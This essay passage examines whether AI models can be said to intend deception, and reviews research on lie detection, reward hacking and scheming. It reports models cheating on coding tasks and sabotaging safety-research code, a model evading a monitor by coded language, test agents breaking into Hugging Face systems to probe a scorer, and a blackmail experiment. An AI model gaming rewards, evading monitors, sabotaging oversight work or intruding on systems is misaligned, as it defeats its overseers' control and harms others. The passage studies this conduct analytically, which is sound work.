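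The same problem is clearer in a model that Anthropic trained to cheat on programming tasks. It first learned about ways to cheat from made-up documents, and was only later rewarded for cheating. Words such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" were already prominent in its lists after the first stage, and became more prominent after the reward training. A novelist who has just researched fraud might have the same words in mind without intending to commit it. To show that the words reflect an intention to cheat, we need evidence that they lead to the cheating.

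The method can also miss intentions. A model may carry out a well-practised task without using these states, as it did when it continued the Spanish passage, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that misaligned behaviour might become automatic in the same way. If the knowing assistant has told thousands of customers that their refunds are on the way, "lie" might no longer appear on any list. We still blame people who lie out of habit, but it is less clear that a network acting out of habit has an aim.

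### Why deception is hard to label

To test a lie detector, we need examples that we already know to be lies. Smith and colleagues think we don't have enough of them for AI systems. They are interested in strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To separate it from simpler behaviour, they adapt a classification of deception in animals:

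- **Passive:** a stick insect looks like a twig whatever it does.
- **Conditioned:** an opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, even when it doesn't need to go out.
- **Tactical:** a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe.

If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining works. We could test the knowing assistant in a similar way by having the customer say that her bank has no record of the payment. If the assistant repeats that the refund went out yesterday, its reply may be just a conditioned response to complaints. If it changes its story to fit what she now knows, for example by blaming a delay at the bank, it seems to be keeping track of what she believes.

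Smith and colleagues give an example of how a trained system's behaviour can have more than one explanation. Researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a reflex of describing some nationalities more harshly. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a reflex, but they say that only further investigation could settle the question.

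Role-play adds another difficulty, because it is hard to accuse a model of deceiving someone it is treating as a character in a story. In one test, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a breach from the President. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, it also described its own posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing a story. When asked who would most likely write such instructions, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

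In other cases, the instructions seem to change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different developer, and had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. By contrast, when a user told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it nearly always dropped the characters from the secret service test and similar tests. If Gemini really believes it is Qwen in that conversation, its answer is an honest mistake, like the mistaken assistant's, even though it gives a different answer in other conversations.

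These difficulties arise because we usually rely on some mental states to infer others. If we know what someone wants and what she does, we can often infer what she believes. We can guess that a hungry animal wants food, but nobody is sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In a plain conversation, the model's only actions are statements, so we can't check them against anything else it does. An assistant that can issue refunds is easier to judge. If it tells the customer that the money has gone out and then puts the same refund on a list of payments still to make, the second action is evidence that its record marks the refund as "unsent".

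Smith and colleagues considered several ways around the problem and found none sufficient. Researchers could look for statements that a model believes to be false without asking why it made them, but they would still need to know what it believes. A model's written reasoning can provide clear examples of deception, but a detector trained on those examples might detect only deception that a model plans in writing. Training a model to hold a particular false belief doesn't guarantee that it will, so researchers still have to test for the belief. Smith and colleagues recommend studying agents that act in more realistic settings, and they don't conclude that the task is hopeless.

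### Permission to cheat

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied its effects on the model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. While learning to cheat, the model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. For example, when asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

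They then repeated the reward training with instructions that made cheating acceptable. In one version, they told the model to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help the developers understand their training tasks. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. Similarly, the models fine-tuned on insecure code did not turn malicious when the code was for a security class.

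Two employees might both break a window, one to get into the office at night and the other because her manager asked her to test the alarm. They would be doing the same thing with different intentions. The two models may also have cheated with different intentions, one to get away with something and the other to follow instructions. If so, each could have become more like an agent that acts on that kind of intention.

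A simpler explanation involves no intentions. Training makes the rewarded reply more likely, given the text before it. If that text includes permission to cheat, training can succeed by strengthening a connection between permission and cheating, which has little effect when the permission is absent. If the text doesn't include permission, training has to make cheating more likely in general. Unauthorised cheating probably occurs alongside other bad behaviour in the model's pretraining texts, so making it more likely might make the other behaviour more likely too.

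These explanations may be less different than they seem. If the first model regularly sabotages safety research and hides the evidence, a functionalist has some reason to attribute bad aims to it, whatever process produced them. But even if the model has those aims at the end of training, it wasn't necessarily acting on them when it first cheated, since they could have developed later.

Researchers could test whether the two models cheat from different motives by comparing them at the moment of cheating, early in training. If only one had states related to concealment, and removing those states made it cheat less, this would be evidence that the motives differed. The researchers would have to account for one model having just read the word "cheat" in its instructions.

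### Motives in the wild

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and reported in August that they seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

This claim about motive has consequences we can check. An agent that wants the answers should copy them and stop looking, while one that wants to understand the scorer should keep looking and may ignore answers in plain view. But an agent can have both aims, just as someone may want to know how an exam is marked only to get a better mark. If so, METR's finding is evidence of the agents' immediate aim but leaves open what they wanted it for. Hundreds of agents took part, and some may have joined only because others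 asked them to, so a motive that explains the attack as a whole may not have been every agent's.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warn against reading too much into such records. They compare research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues aims of its own, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Some people took this for a new compound word, but she might just have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who had raised hopes for a chimpanzee called Nim, later concluded from recordings that Nim was largely copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think that scheming research also relies too much on striking anecdotes, lacks clear hypotheses and control conditions, and uses words like "pretend" and "want" without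 first justifying them.

The criticism applies more to a single alarming transcript than to the blackmail experiment, which compared 180 runs with another 180 that differed in one respect. Terrace could not return Nim to the same moment and change one thing in his brain. Research on animal deception also improved after its early mistakes. Smith and colleagues share many of Summerfield's doubts about current evidence, but they cite later studies of sophisticated social deception in primates and ravens, and believe that strategic deception by AI systems can in principle be identified too.

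Some safety researchers might answer that the vocabulary hardly matters, because a system that sabotages its developers' work is dangerous whether or not it wants to. This is a good answer when deciding whether to switch the system off, but it doesn't help in deciding whether the system lied. Summerfield's complaint about vocabulary still applies to that second question, even when the experiments are careful. Gurnee and colleagues describe the words "fake" and "secretly" as a representation of "deceptive intent". They have good evidence that the concepts are present in the model, but they have not shown that the concepts function as an intention there.
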